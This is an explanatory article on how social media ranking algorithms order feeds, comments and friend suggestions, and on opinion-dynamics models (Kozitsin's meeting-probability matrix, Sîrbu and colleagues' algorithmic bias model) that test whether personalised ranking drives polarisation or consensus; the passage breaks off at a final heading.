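# How social media ranking algorithms decide who interacts with whom, and what this does to polarisation and consensus

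## What feed ranking and opinion models are

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X hold far more posts than anyone has time to read, so they use ranking algorithms to order or filter the posts, comments or accounts each user sees. Because most posts come from other users, these algorithms also affect whose views reach whom. The field of opinion dynamics studies how people's views change through contact with others. Its researchers, many of them physicists, sociologists or control theorists, write rules for how people meet and influence each other, then use mathematics or simulation to work out what opinions a whole population ends up with. Some of their models now include a ranking algorithm, to find out whether ranking drives people into opposed camps or towards agreement.

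Social media existed before ranked feeds. Instagram opened in 2010 with a single chronological stream of photos. The company's head, Mosseri (2021), writes in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* that by 2016 people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections, and the company began to rank posts. Twitter, now X, introduced ranking in the same year. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes a longer shift behind both changes. Early platforms showed users only what the accounts they followed had posted. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and newer products such as TikTok's main feed pick posts by predicted interest, with little regard for whom the user follows. Real platforms mix all of these, but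 over time users' choices of whom to follow have come to determine less of what they see.

### How a feed gets its order

Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube and found that all five use the same pipeline, which selects candidate posts, ranks them and assembles the feed.

A ranking system first gathers a pool of candidate posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook does this for posts from a user's own connections. Facebook starts with everything that friends, followed Pages and groups have shared, minus posts flagged for breaking the rules. A quick, rough model then cuts this to about 500 posts, because careful predictions for every post and every user would take too long. Some platforms draw candidates from a wider range of sources. When Edelson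 and her co-authors examined X's main feed, half of its candidates came from sources the user had not opted to see.

For each remaining post, machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, reshare it or scroll past. They extrapolate from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan groups the signs that users are similar into network (whom they follow and reply to), behaviour (which posts they have engaged with) and demographics (age, gender, language, place). Behaviour matters most because there is so much data on it, while demographics help mainly with new users. These inputs need not include political opinion, but a system can infer traits such as age or race from viewing records without anyone asking for them, and it can presumably infer political leaning too.

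The system now has several predictions per post and needs one number. The usual answer is a weighted sum:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user reacts to this post in a given way, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Suppose a comment weighs ten times as much as a like. A cousin's post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. An argumentative neighbour's post with chances of 4% and 3% scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34, so it ranks first. If both weights were 1, the cousin's post would rank first, with 0.11 to the neighbour's 0.07. The company can therefore change whose post comes first by changing only the weights. Ordering content by predicted reactions is called engagement ranking.

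Once the posts have scores, the system ranks them, separates consecutive posts by the same author, inserts advertisements and demotes some material that the company considers harmful. It may also add a few unfamiliar posts to test for new interests, so even a heavily personalised feed can include posts unlike those the user has chosen before.

### Comments and suggested accounts

Platforms also use ranking outside the main feed. Kozitsin (2022), in *Modeling Opinion Dynamics*, uses "ranking algorithm" for algorithms that prioritise the news feed, sort the comments under a post or recommend new friends.

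Comment ranking matters because strangers meet in comment threads. In Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, the comments at the top of a thread may be the user's own, their friends' or the post author's. The system scores the other comments on their relevance to the post, their popularity among all viewers, and predictions such as whether they will draw meaningful replies. It also filters out comments that may break the rules. Under a newspaper's post with two thousand comments, a reader will probably see a friend's comment first if there is one, and will otherwise mostly see popular comments from strangers.

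Suggested accounts affect who interacts with whom more slowly than feed ranking does. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, dated December 2024, describes a system that gathers profiles, such as friends of friends and members of the same groups, and ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each. Its predictions include the chance that the user sends a friend request and the chance that the other person accepts it. Link recommendation of this kind changes the network itself, so after one accepted request, the new friend's posts enter the candidate pool for every later feed. Because the system looks among friends of friends, it also tends to add ties within existing circles.

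### From the order of posts to the choice of people

The order of posts matters because users don't read everything in their feeds. Mosseri wrote that most look at less than half of their feed, so most of a person's followers never see a given post.

A post's position within the visible part of a feed matters too. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) report on a feed they run on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. The feed collects posts about academic papers from the accounts each user follows. Users were four times more likely to like a post that appeared first than one that never rose above fifth place. The feed shows the newest posts first, so no algorithm had moved the most likeable ones to the top, but freshness could explain part of the gap.

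A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. They rotated the same ten posts through the ranks, so that different participants saw a given post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut the odds that a participant chose it by about 40%. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position among their reasons. Rank made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made a post seemed, so it affected attention rather than judgement. The effect on attention is probably larger on a live feed, because participants had two minutes to look at ten posts, whereas someone scrolling on a phone may never reach the sixth.

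The order of posts in a feed affects whose opinions a user sees. If Ana and Ben both write about a new tax, and Carla's feed places Ana's post first and Ben's fortieth, Carla will probably see Ana's opinion today and miss Ben's. In opinion models, Ana is the source, the user whose opinion Carla sees, and Carla is the recipient, who may change her mind. Because Carla has limited time, ranking one person's post higher makes her more likely to see that person's opinion and less likely to see others'.

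Meetings between agents are an imperfect model of a feed. A user may read someone's posts without that person ever seeing theirs. One post can also reach thousands of people at once, while most opinion models have agents meet in pairs. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, warn that modelling communication in pairs affects the results. When modellers switched from one-to-one to one-to-many messages in Robert Axelrod's well-known model of cultural spread, the population became more likely to fragment and some agents became more likely to be isolated.

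### The two parts of an opinion model

An agent-based opinion model simulates a population in which each agent holds an opinion, either a category (such as for or against) or a number on a scale. Opinions change through repeated meetings between agents. A selection rule gives the probability that a particular pair communicates, and an influence rule gives the change in the recipient's opinion if they do.

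Kozitsin's model separates feed ranking from opinion change. At each step, the program draws a recipient at random, then draws a source from the recipient's contacts. A ranking function sets the probability that the two communicate, which may depend on their opinions and on other attributes such as age or favourite football team. If they communicate, a separate table gives the probability of each opinion the recipient might hold next. A platform can change the ranking function quickly, but it has much less control over how people respond to each other, which the table describes.

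Separating the rules also shows what evidence a study would need. Suppose a user shifts towards a friend's view after one in five of the friend's posts. The feed may be showing the user half of the friend's posts, each with a 40% chance of persuading them (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), or 80% of the posts, each with a 25% chance (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). Both cases produce the same rate of opinion change, so a study would also need to record which posts the user saw.

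### Four influence rules

Take opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and a recipient at 0.2.

**Assimilation** means moving towards the opinion one has met. In the simplest version the recipient covers a fixed fraction μ of the distance:

new opinion = old opinion + μ × (source's opinion − old opinion)

With μ = 0.25 and a source at 0.6, a recipient at 0.2 moves to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3. Under this rule nobody moves past the source, so no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start. If everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others, repeated assimilation brings the population's opinions together.

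**Bounded confidence** adds a limit, usually written ε, on how far a source's opinion can be from the recipient's and still have an effect. Krause proposed such a model, as did Deffuant and Weisbuch independently, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018). With ε = 0.3, the source at 0.6 is too far away to move the recipient from 0.2, but a source at 0.4 would move it to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

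A rule that limits influence to people with similar opinions can describe either who interacts or who is persuaded. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022) describes agents who interact only if their opinions are similar enough, which sounds like a selection rule. The *Tutorial* describes people who are insensitive to distant opinions, which is an influence rule. The arithmetic is identical, but the difference matters greatly for a platform. Showing people more posts with distant opinions would change the outcome under a selection rule and have no effect under an influence rule.

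**Repulsion** means moving away from an opinion that is very different from one's own. The survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes Jager and Amblard's 2005 model as bounded confidence with an added repulsion term. If repulsion begins at a distance of 0.6 and the recipient at 0.2 meets a source at 0.9, the distance is 0.7 and the recipient moves away from the source, to 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.025. A source between 0.5 and 0.8 would leave this recipient unmoved. Keijzer and Mäs call the process rejection and explain that people want to differ from those they dislike, and tend to dislike those with very distant views. Unlike assimilation, repulsion can push agents beyond the population's initial range of opinions. It also produced more fragmentation than ordinary bounded confidence in *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized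 Communities* (2023).

**Reinforcement** means becoming more extreme after meeting someone who leans the same way. In one explanation, persuasive-argument theory, people exchange arguments rather than positions. If a person's opinion is the share of the arguments they know that are in favour, two friends who each know three arguments for a policy and two against both stand at 0.6. When one mentions a supporting argument the other had not heard, the listener knows four for and two against, and moves to 0.67. Assimilation would have changed nothing, because the friends already agreed. An opponent would more likely have supplied an argument against and moved the listener towards the middle. Reinforcement and repulsion therefore lead to opposite predictions about the effect of personalisation.

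### Consensus, fragmentation and polarisation

Consensus means that all agents hold the same or nearly the same opinion. Fragmentation means that several separate opinion groups persist, whether or not they are far apart. Polarisation is narrower and means that opinions gather in opposed camps that are far apart, with few agents in between.

Definitions of polarisation vary. Peralta and colleagues define it by the number of opinion groups. In their bounded-confidence simulations of 1,000 agents, a confidence limit of ε = 0.5 led to consensus near the initial average, while a limit of 0.2 led to two groups. They call two groups "polarisation" and three or more "fragmentation". A narrower definition also considers the distance between groups, so the presence of two groups is not enough.

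The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of word. One common measure is the number of clusters, for instance groups of agents whose opinions lie within 0.1 of each other. Another is the spread of opinions, such as the standard deviation. A third, assortativity, also uses the network. For numerical opinions, it is the correlation between the opinions at the two ends of each link, with every link counted in both directions. It ranges from −1, when people are linked mainly to those who differ from them, to 1, when they are linked to those who agree with them.

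These measures can give conflicting results with only six agents. In this example, the agents form a ring, and each is linked to its two neighbours.

| State | Opinions around the ring | Clusters | Standard deviation | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far camps, sitting together | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Far camps, alternating | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Near camps, sitting together | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
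| Three camps | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Consensus | 0.5 throughout | 1 | 0 | undefined |

Alternating the members of the far camps changes assortativity from 0.33 to −1 but leaves the cluster count and the standard deviation the same. The near camps are only 0.2 apart, and few people would call them polarised, but only the standard deviation distinguishes them from the far camps. If two agents move from the far camps to the middle, the number of clusters rises and the standard deviation falls, so one researcher could correctly report more fragmentation while another correctly reports less polarisation. Assortativity is undefined at full consensus because it is a correlation, which can't be calculated when all opinions are the same.

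Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side. It can rise or fall while opinions stay the same, and researchers usually measure it with survey questions. The table has no column for how the agents feel about each other.

### The personalisation-polarisation hypothesis

The best-known claim about ranking and polarisation comes from the activist Eli Pariser, who popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. He warned that personalised services would show users content resembling their earlier choices and hide content that might challenge them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had similar concerns about the internet in general, which helps like-minded people, especially those with extreme views, find each other and harden each other's opinions. Keijzer and Mäs call the combined claim the personalization-polarization hypothesis. It holds that personalisation increases the share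 of like-minded content and contacts users meet, that this reinforces their existing opinions, and that users on the left and right therefore move further apart. Barack Obama gave a version of this warning in his farewell address as US president, as did Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, in his 2018 Christmas message.

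## The ranking algorithm as a table of meeting probabilities

A model that tests the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis has to specify how the algorithm affects meetings between users. Kozitsin, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, represents this effect as a table called the matrix F. For each pair of user profiles, F gives the probability that the algorithm lets users with those profiles communicate. Kozitsin's *Linking theory and empirics* (2021) introduced the earlier version of the model and fitted it to social network data. In that version, the algorithm blocked a meeting with a fixed probability if the two users' opinions were further apart than some threshold. F includes that rule as a special case.

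### Profiles and the transition matrix

Every agent in the 2022 model has an opinion and some non-opinion attributes, such as age, gender or number of followers. Each attribute takes a limited number of values, so ages have to go into bands. A profile is one combination of an opinion and attribute values. Kozitsin's example has two opinions (−1 and 1) and two age groups (a and b), which makes four profiles. The opinions could stand for being against or for a policy, and the age groups for younger and older people.

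The transition matrix contains the influence rule. Its entry p(r, s, k) is the probability that a recipient with profile r has profile k after meeting a source with profile s. For each pair of r and s, these probabilities add up to 1 over all k. The simplest rule is imitation, in which the recipient always adopts the source's opinion. Physicists call this the voter model.

With more than two opinions, one matrix can combine several influence rules. Gezha and Kozitsin (2026), in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, use these probabilities for a scale with two extremes and a neutral position:

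| Recipient before | Source | Against afterwards | Neutral afterwards | For afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Against | Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Against | For | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Neutral | Against | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | For | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The probabilities for recipients who support the policy mirror those for recipients who oppose it. An opponent moves to neutral after 20% of meetings with a neutral source but only 10% of meetings with a supporter, which is a soft form of bounded confidence. A neutral recipient who meets a supporter or an opponent moves towards that person's position in 25% of meetings and away from it in 5%, so the table also includes assimilation and a little repulsion.

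Kozitsin includes attributes other than opinion because people respond to some people differently than to others. The paper cites research in which younger people were easier to influence, more educated people were harder to influence, and people were more likely to agree the more traits they shared. The transition matrix can therefore hold different probabilities for each pairing. Gezha and Kozitsin's version groups users into types by their combination of non-opinion attributes, and the table above applies to users of different types. When a neutral recipient and an extreme source are of the same type, the recipient's chance of adopting the source's opinion is 35% instead of 25%.

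Some attributes stay the same over the period a model covers. In a simulation of one year, Kozitsin treats age as fixed, so every entry for a meeting that changes the recipient's age is 0. Whether a user is a bot is another attribute. A bot can influence others but never changes its own opinion. Ordinary users may respond differently to bots than to each other, though it isn't obvious which they would find more persuasive. Kozitsin (2022), in *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, points out that people meet bots by chance but choose their friends, which suggests that friends have more influence. But bots may spread unusually viral and persuasive material.

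With M profiles, the matrix has M³ entries, one for each combination of recipient, source and outcome. The four-profile example has 64, of which 32 are 0 because age is fixed. Five opinions, two genders and six age bands would make 60 profiles and 216,000 entries. Most of these would also be 0, since only the opinion can change, but 18,000 would remain. F would need another 3,600, one for each pairing of recipient and source. A dataset of a million observed contacts would contain fewer than 300 per pairing on average, and far fewer for pairings of rare profiles. Researchers who want to fit the full model to real users will probably have to merge groups or assume that many groups respond alike.

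### The matrix F

The entry of F for a recipient with profile r and a source with profile s is written f(r, s). If the algorithm blocks a meeting, nobody's opinion changes in that step. Kozitsin's example uses these probabilities:

| Recipient | Source: against, younger | Source: against, older | Source: for, younger | Source: for, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, younger | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
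| Against, older | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| For, younger | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| For, older | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Two agents with the same profile always communicate once the program has drawn them. A difference in age lowers the probability to 0.8, a difference in opinion to 0.6, and a difference in both to 0.4. This F favours neither opinion over the other. It is also symmetric, so younger opponents are as likely to see older supporters' posts as older supporters are to see theirs. Kozitsin also allows asymmetric matrices, which seem necessary for modelling real feeds. For example, if number of followers were an attribute, users with few followers might often see posts from users with many, who would rarely see theirs.

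Kozitsin doesn't calculate how this F changes the mix of people whom users meet, but we can work it out for four groups of equal size. If the program draws a younger opponent as the recipient 100 times, it draws a source from each group about 25 times. F lets through all 25 meetings with younger opponents, 20 with older opponents, 15 with younger supporters and 10 with older supporters. Of these 70 meetings, 25 are with supporters, so the share of meetings across opinions falls from 50% to about 36%. By symmetry, the figure is the same for the other three groups.

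In the model, F reduces the number of meetings as well as changing their mix. In a real feed, when a ranking algorithm moves one post down, another takes its place and the user goes on reading. Gezha and Kozitsin acknowledge this limitation of the model. The table below compares the two cases. Its last column assumes that the recipient meets someone else whenever F blocks a meeting, and that the replacement meetings have the same mix as the ones F lets through.

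| Per 100 draws | No ranking | F, blocked meetings lost | F, blocked meetings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the same opinion | 50 | 45 | 64 |
| Meetings with the other opinion | 50 | 25 | 36 |
| All meetings | 100 | 70 | 100 |

In the model, personalisation raises the share of like-minded content users see, as the personalisation-polarisation hypothesis assumes, but the number of like-minded meetings falls slightly, from 50 to 45. If opinions change by reinforcement, a model that does not replace blocked meetings could therefore understate the effect of personalisation.

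### From single meetings to population shares

A simulation follows each agent separately, whereas a mean-field approximation uses equations for the share of the population with each profile. The approximation assumes a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Kozitsin derives the equations by working out what can happen in a single step.

Let N be the number of agents and y(k) the share of them with profile k. The probability that the program draws a recipient with profile r is y(r). The probability that it then draws a source with profile s is y(s), if the population is large enough to ignore the fact that agents can't meet themselves. The two communicate with probability f(r, s), and the recipient then ends up with profile k with probability p(r, s, k). The probability that all of this happens in one step is the product:

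y(r) × y(s) × f(r, s) × p(r, s, k)

Group k gains a member when a recipient from another group ends up with profile k, and loses one when a recipient from group k ends up with a different profile. The probabilities of a gain and a loss in one step are:

gain = sum of y(r) y(s) f(r, s) p(r, s, k), over all s and all r except k

loss = sum of y(k) y(s) f(k, s) [1 − p(k, s, k)], over all s

The expected number of agents in group k therefore changes by gain − loss in one step, and the group's share changes by 1/N of that. Kozitsin measures time in units of N steps, written τ, so that each agent is the recipient once per unit on average. A step lasts 1/N units, and the two factors of 1/N cancel. In a large population the random departures from the expected change are small, which gives:

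dy(k)/dτ = Σ y(r) y(s) f(r, s) p(r, s, k) − y(k) Σ y(s) f(k, s)

The first sum runs over all recipients and sources, including recipients who already have profile k, and the second runs over all sources. The first term is the rate at which meetings end with the recipient having profile k. The second is the rate at which members of group k are recipients in meetings. If a member of group k keeps the same profile after a meeting, that meeting counts once in each term and cancels out.

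### Imitation with two opinions

Kozitsin's paper stops at the general equation. The examples below, which aren't in the paper, apply it to imitation. Suppose there are two opinions and no other attributes. Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of agents who hold them, and let f₂₁ be the probability that F lets a recipient with opinion 2 communicate with a source with opinion 1. Because every recipient adopts the source's opinion, the equation for opinion 1 becomes:

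dy₁/dτ = f₁₁y₁² + f₂₁y₂y₁ − y₁(f₁₁y₁ + f₁₂y₂) = y₁y₂(f₂₁ − f₁₂)

Meetings between people who agree change nobody's mind, so they drop out of the calculation. If F is symmetric, f₂₁ equals f₁₂ and neither opinion gains on average. This holds whether the algorithm lets through 90% or 10% of meetings between people who disagree. *Binary Opinion Space in the SCARDO Model* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2022) reports the same result for the model without ranking, where each opinion's share stays constant if both opinions are equally persuasive and nobody abandons an opinion after meeting someone who shares it.

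However, a single population can behave differently from the average. The equation matched the same paper's simulations fairly well as long as agents sometimes abandoned an opinion that the source shared. Under pure imitation they never do. If F is also symmetric, each opinion is as likely to gain a supporter as to lose one at every step, so the number of supporters goes up and down at random until one opinion has disappeared. A finite population always ends in consensus unless F blocks every meeting between agents with different opinions. A symmetric F that allows half of those meetings only doubles the average time to consensus.

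In this model, a modest asymmetry in F has a much stronger effect on the outcome than strong personalisation that treats both opinions equally. Suppose f₂₁ is 0.6 and f₁₂ is 0.4, so that people with opinion 2 see the other side somewhat more often than people with opinion 1 do. From an even split, opinion 1 reaches 90% after about 11 units of time, when each agent has been drawn as the recipient about 11 times. Even if opinion 1 starts with only 10% of the population, it reaches 90% after about 22 units, and opinion 2 eventually disappears.

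The result for symmetric ranking holds only if blocked meetings are lost rather than replaced. Suppose instead that every recipient meets someone at each draw, and that a source with the other opinion is half as likely to be chosen as a like-minded one. If 60% of people hold opinion 1, the majority have 25% of their meetings with the minority (0.2 out of 0.8), while the minority have 43% of theirs with the majority (0.3 out of 0.7). People in the minority see more of the other side because there are fewer like-minded posts to fill their feeds. In one unit of time, about 15% of the population would switch from opinion 1 to opinion 2 and about 17% would switch the other way, so the majority grows even though the ranking rule is the same for both opinions.

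Kozitsin's four-profile F also shows that matching by age can affect how long groups disagree, even before considering age as a stand-in for opinion. Suppose the two age groups are the same size, and 80% of younger people but only 20% of older people support a policy. If people imitate those they meet, ages stay fixed and blocked meetings are not replaced, overall support stays at 50% with or without ranking, but the gap between the age groups shrinks. The gap halves in about 0.7 units of time without ranking and about 1.7 units with Kozitsin's F, because only meetings across both age and opinion can close it, and F allows only 40% of those. A measure based only on the overall shares would not detect this delay.

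### What the paper proves

Kozitsin proves that, for any starting shares, the equations have exactly one solution, which exists for all later times. The shares never become negative and always add up to 1. The solution depends smoothly on F, on the transition matrix and on the starting shares, so a small change in the ranking algorithm produces only a small change in the shares at any given time.

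Despite this smoothness, a small change in ranking can have a large effect on the final outcome. In the two-opinion example, if f₂₁ − f₁₂ is 0.01, opinion 1 grows from an even split to 52.5% of the population after ten units of time, and in the long run it wins everyone over. If the difference is −0.01, opinion 1 falls to 47.5% over the same period and eventually disappears. If people really behaved like this, an experiment lasting a few weeks could find almost no effect from a ranking change that would eventually decide the outcome.

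The paper contains no data or simulations. Kozitsin mentions that ranking algorithms may draw users into filter bubbles but derives no result on polarisation. The proofs hold for any F, whether it favours similar or dissimilar users, so they can't show whether personalisation polarises people. As a next step, Kozitsin proposes fitting the model to data that track the same users over time and include their other attributes, to see whether those attributes change its predictions.

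The assumption that anyone can meet anyone also describes social networks poorly, because people mostly see posts from their own circles. Gezha, Gubanov and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Моделирование процессов формирования мнений* ("Modelling opinion formation processes"). They ran the agent-based model ten times each on an artificial network of 2,000 agents and a network of 27,861 users of the Russian platform VKontakte. Both networks had dense communities of similar people. The equation that assumes everyone can meet everyone matched the simulations poorly. A version that divides the population into blocks, with separate probabilities for ties within each block and between each pair of blocks, was closer but still didn't match them fully.

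### Later versions of the model

The block version comes from *Macroscopic Description of Structured Heterogeneous Online Social Systems with Dynamical Opinions* (Kozitsin and Gezha, 2024), which also lets some users be more active than others. Gezha and Kozitsin (2026) build on it and let the entries of F change over time, so that a platform owner can adjust them to steer opinion.

The 2026 paper compares three ranking rules in a simulation of 5,000 agents, using the three-opinion table given earlier for meetings between types. The simulation had two types of ordinary user, one mostly against and the other mostly for, and 500 bots that sent "for" messages to the type that was mostly against. The first rule applied no ranking. The second let through all meetings within a type, 75% of meetings between types and half of those with bots. The third favoured disagreement by letting through every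 meeting between opposite extremes, 75% of those between neutral and extreme users, and half of those between people who agreed. After 375,000 steps, the neutral group was smallest without ranking, at 38% of all agents, which Gezha and Kozitsin describe as the highest level of polarisation.

So both personalisation by type and its near opposite, a preference for disagreement, reduced polarisation by this measure. The first result is weak evidence about personalisation, because that rule also blocked half the contacts with bots, which were pushing people towards an extreme, and because the influence probabilities made people at the extremes more likely to move to neutral after meeting their own type. The second result follows more directly from the table. A meeting between opposite extremes can only move the recipient to neutral, whereas a meeting with an extreme source often moves a neutral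 recipient away from neutral. If the table had included strong repulsion, a preference for disagreement could have increased polarisation.

Gezha and Kozitsin then work out how an owner should set F to spread one of two opinions. For a version of the equation that advances in small steps, they prove that the best policy is constant over time. Under this policy, users who already hold the favoured opinion see as few posts as possible, from anyone, and everyone else sees as many as possible. In the imitation example, this means making f₂₁ as large and f₁₂ as small as the limits allow. The policy is the same for any number of user types and whatever the bots do. Gezha and Kozitsin have no such formula for three opinions, and when they searched numerically for the best way to depolarise a population, one of their methods gave different policies depending on its starting guess.

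A platform would struggle to follow the two-opinion policy, which requires showing the supporters of one opinion almost nothing. The model does not penalise this, because it leaves out the platform's interest in keeping users engaged. It also has no limit on how many meetings the algorithm can block in total.

The most recent extension, *Optimizing the Social Network in the SCARDO Model* (Gezha, Sukharev and Kozitsin, 2026), covers friend suggestions by letting a platform owner adjust the probability of ties between types of user. In the mean-field equation, this probability multiplies the probability that the ranking algorithm lets a meeting through, so the problem of choosing ties can be turned into one of choosing F. The two interventions still differ because, when a user has fewer ties to one group, the program replaces the lost meetings by drawing sources from the user's other contacts.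 Converting F back into ties may also be inexact, because F can depend on opinions while the probability of a tie depends only on type. A friend-suggestion system that knew users' ages but not their opinions might therefore be unable to carry out the policy that works best for a feed.

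## Simulations that match users by similar opinion

Kozitsin's matrix F can hold any set of meeting probabilities, but many researchers who simulate personalised feeds make two users more likely to meet the closer their opinions are. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added this rule to a bounded-confidence model and compared the results with those of random meetings.

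### Choosing a partner by closeness

In the original model, by Deffuant and colleagues, the program draws both agents at random. Sîrbu and colleagues draw the first agent, i, at random and then choose a partner, j, with this probability:

p(j) = d(i, j)^(−γ) / Σ d(i, k)^(−γ)

Here d is the distance between two opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over everyone except i. The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the bias. Suppose an agent has three possible partners:

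| Distance from the agent's opinion | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 57% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 14% | 5% |

With γ = 0 the choice is random. With γ = 1 a person twice as far away in opinion is half as likely to be the partner, and with γ = 2 a quarter as likely. The bias changes who meets but not the total number of meetings, so the model resembles a feed in which the algorithm replaces each post it hides with another.

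If the partners' opinions are within the confidence limit ε, which Sîrbu and colleagues call tolerance, both agents move to the midpoint between them. Similarity therefore affects both who meets and who is persuaded. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review by Starnini and colleagues, treats limits on influence as a separate mechanism with a psychological basis, such as confirmation bias.

### Lasting disagreement and slow agreement

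Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 agents who started with random opinions and could all meet each other. They ran each combination of γ and tolerance 100 times and counted the opinion groups that remained, giving more weight to large groups. Two equal groups count as 2, and a split of 400 to 100 counts as about 1.5. Because the results are averages over the 100 runs, 1.5 can also mean that half the runs ended in consensus and half in two equal groups.

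Without bias, consensus appeared once tolerance passed about 0.25 to 0.3. Bias raised this threshold. At a tolerance of 0.35, random meetings led to one group, but extra groups appeared once γ reached about 1.3. At a tolerance of 0.32, they appeared from a γ just below 1. At 0.2, where random meetings already left two groups, strong bias pushed the number towards three. This is probably because agents merge with their nearest neighbours before they meet anyone further away, which empties the space between groups. Once a gap is wider than the tolerance, the groups on either side can no longer merge.

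Bias also slowed agreement. Above a tolerance of 0.4, every run ended in a single group, but the time this took rose steeply with the strength of the bias, γ. At 0.4 it grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). Sîrbu and colleagues explain this by adding up the differences in opinion between all pairs of agents. Each meeting that changes opinions reduces this total, and the reduction depends on how far apart the two agents were. A strong bias mostly pairs agents who already agree, so each meeting reduces the total only slightly.

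When Sîrbu and colleagues set tolerance to 1, so that any opinion could influence any other, the population always reached consensus, however slowly. Lasting fragmentation in this model therefore needs both a limit on influence and a biased feed, whereas the slowdown needs only assimilation. Close to the boundary, slow consensus and lasting fragmentation are hard to tell apart while a simulation is running. With a tolerance of 0.32 and γ = 1.1, two groups coexisted for a while and then merged in some runs, but never merged in others.

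Sîrbu and colleagues' curve for the time to agreement suggests that weak bias does not hinder consensus in practice, although they conclude that it does. The table below gives values from that curve, which they drew as a visual guide for a tolerance of 0.4. To show how strong each bias is, the table also gives the share of meetings that an agent in the middle of the scale would have with the closest tenth of the population at the start, if opinions were evenly spaced.

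| γ | Meetings with the closest tenth | Meetings per agent before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 38 |
| 1 | 63% | 95 |
| 1.3 | 81% | 400 |
| 1.5 | 89% | 1,850 |

A γ of 0.5 almost triples contact with the most like-minded people but delays agreement by only about 10%. Whether the longer delays matter depends on how often people influence each other, which the model does not specify. At ten influential meetings a day, 95 meetings would take about ten days and 1,850 would take about six months. Real delays would probably be much longer, because few people move halfway to someone else's opinion after one post.

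The delays also depend on the minimum distance set in the program. To avoid dividing by zero, the program treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes agents who already agree extremely likely to meet. Suppose the population has settled into two equal groups 0.3 apart. Half of an agent's meetings are with the other group when there is no bias, but only about one in 3,000 is when γ = 1. With a minimum distance of 0.01, it would be about one in 30.

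### What "polarisation" means in this model

Sîrbu and colleagues measured polarisation as the average distance between pairs of opinions, and found it was higher with bias than without. But their argument about the slowdown implies that this distance can never rise during a run, because every effective meeting lowers it. So bias leaves people further apart than random meetings would, but no further apart than they were at the start. The personalisation-polarisation hypothesis makes the stronger claim that left and right move apart, which can't happen in a model with only assimilation.

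This measure was new in the published version. The same team's 2018 preprint, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, used "polarization" to mean the growing number of groups. The preprint averaged 85 runs rather than 100, but the thresholds and the growth rate of about 3.4 were the same. In the preprint, the team expected the slowdown to occur in any other model of opinion dynamics, but in the published version they narrowed this to many other models with attraction.

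In other tests, consensus was harder to reach when the starting opinions had a gap in the middle or the population was smaller. The results were the same on an artificial network where each new member arrived with five links, but more groups formed when each arrived with only one. Sîrbu and colleagues cite a study in which homophily made consensus more likely in the Deffuant model. They suggest the results differ because their own model occasionally let people with very different views meet, while the one in that study never did.

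The starting network and opinions can even reverse the effect of algorithmic bias. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds mass media and agents who differ in tolerance to the model. Algorithmic bias depolarised the discussion in its simulations, which started from a real Twitter network of Italian users who disagreed about footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020.

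Simulations like these can show that when people ignore distant opinions, a feed that strongly favours close ones can be enough to keep a population divided when it would otherwise have agreed. They can't show how strong this bias is on Facebook or X, because the modellers choose its strength, γ. To compare a real feed with the threshold of 1.3, researchers would need to know how often it shows users opinions at each distance from their own, and how often it would do so without personalisation.

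### Timelines with limited space

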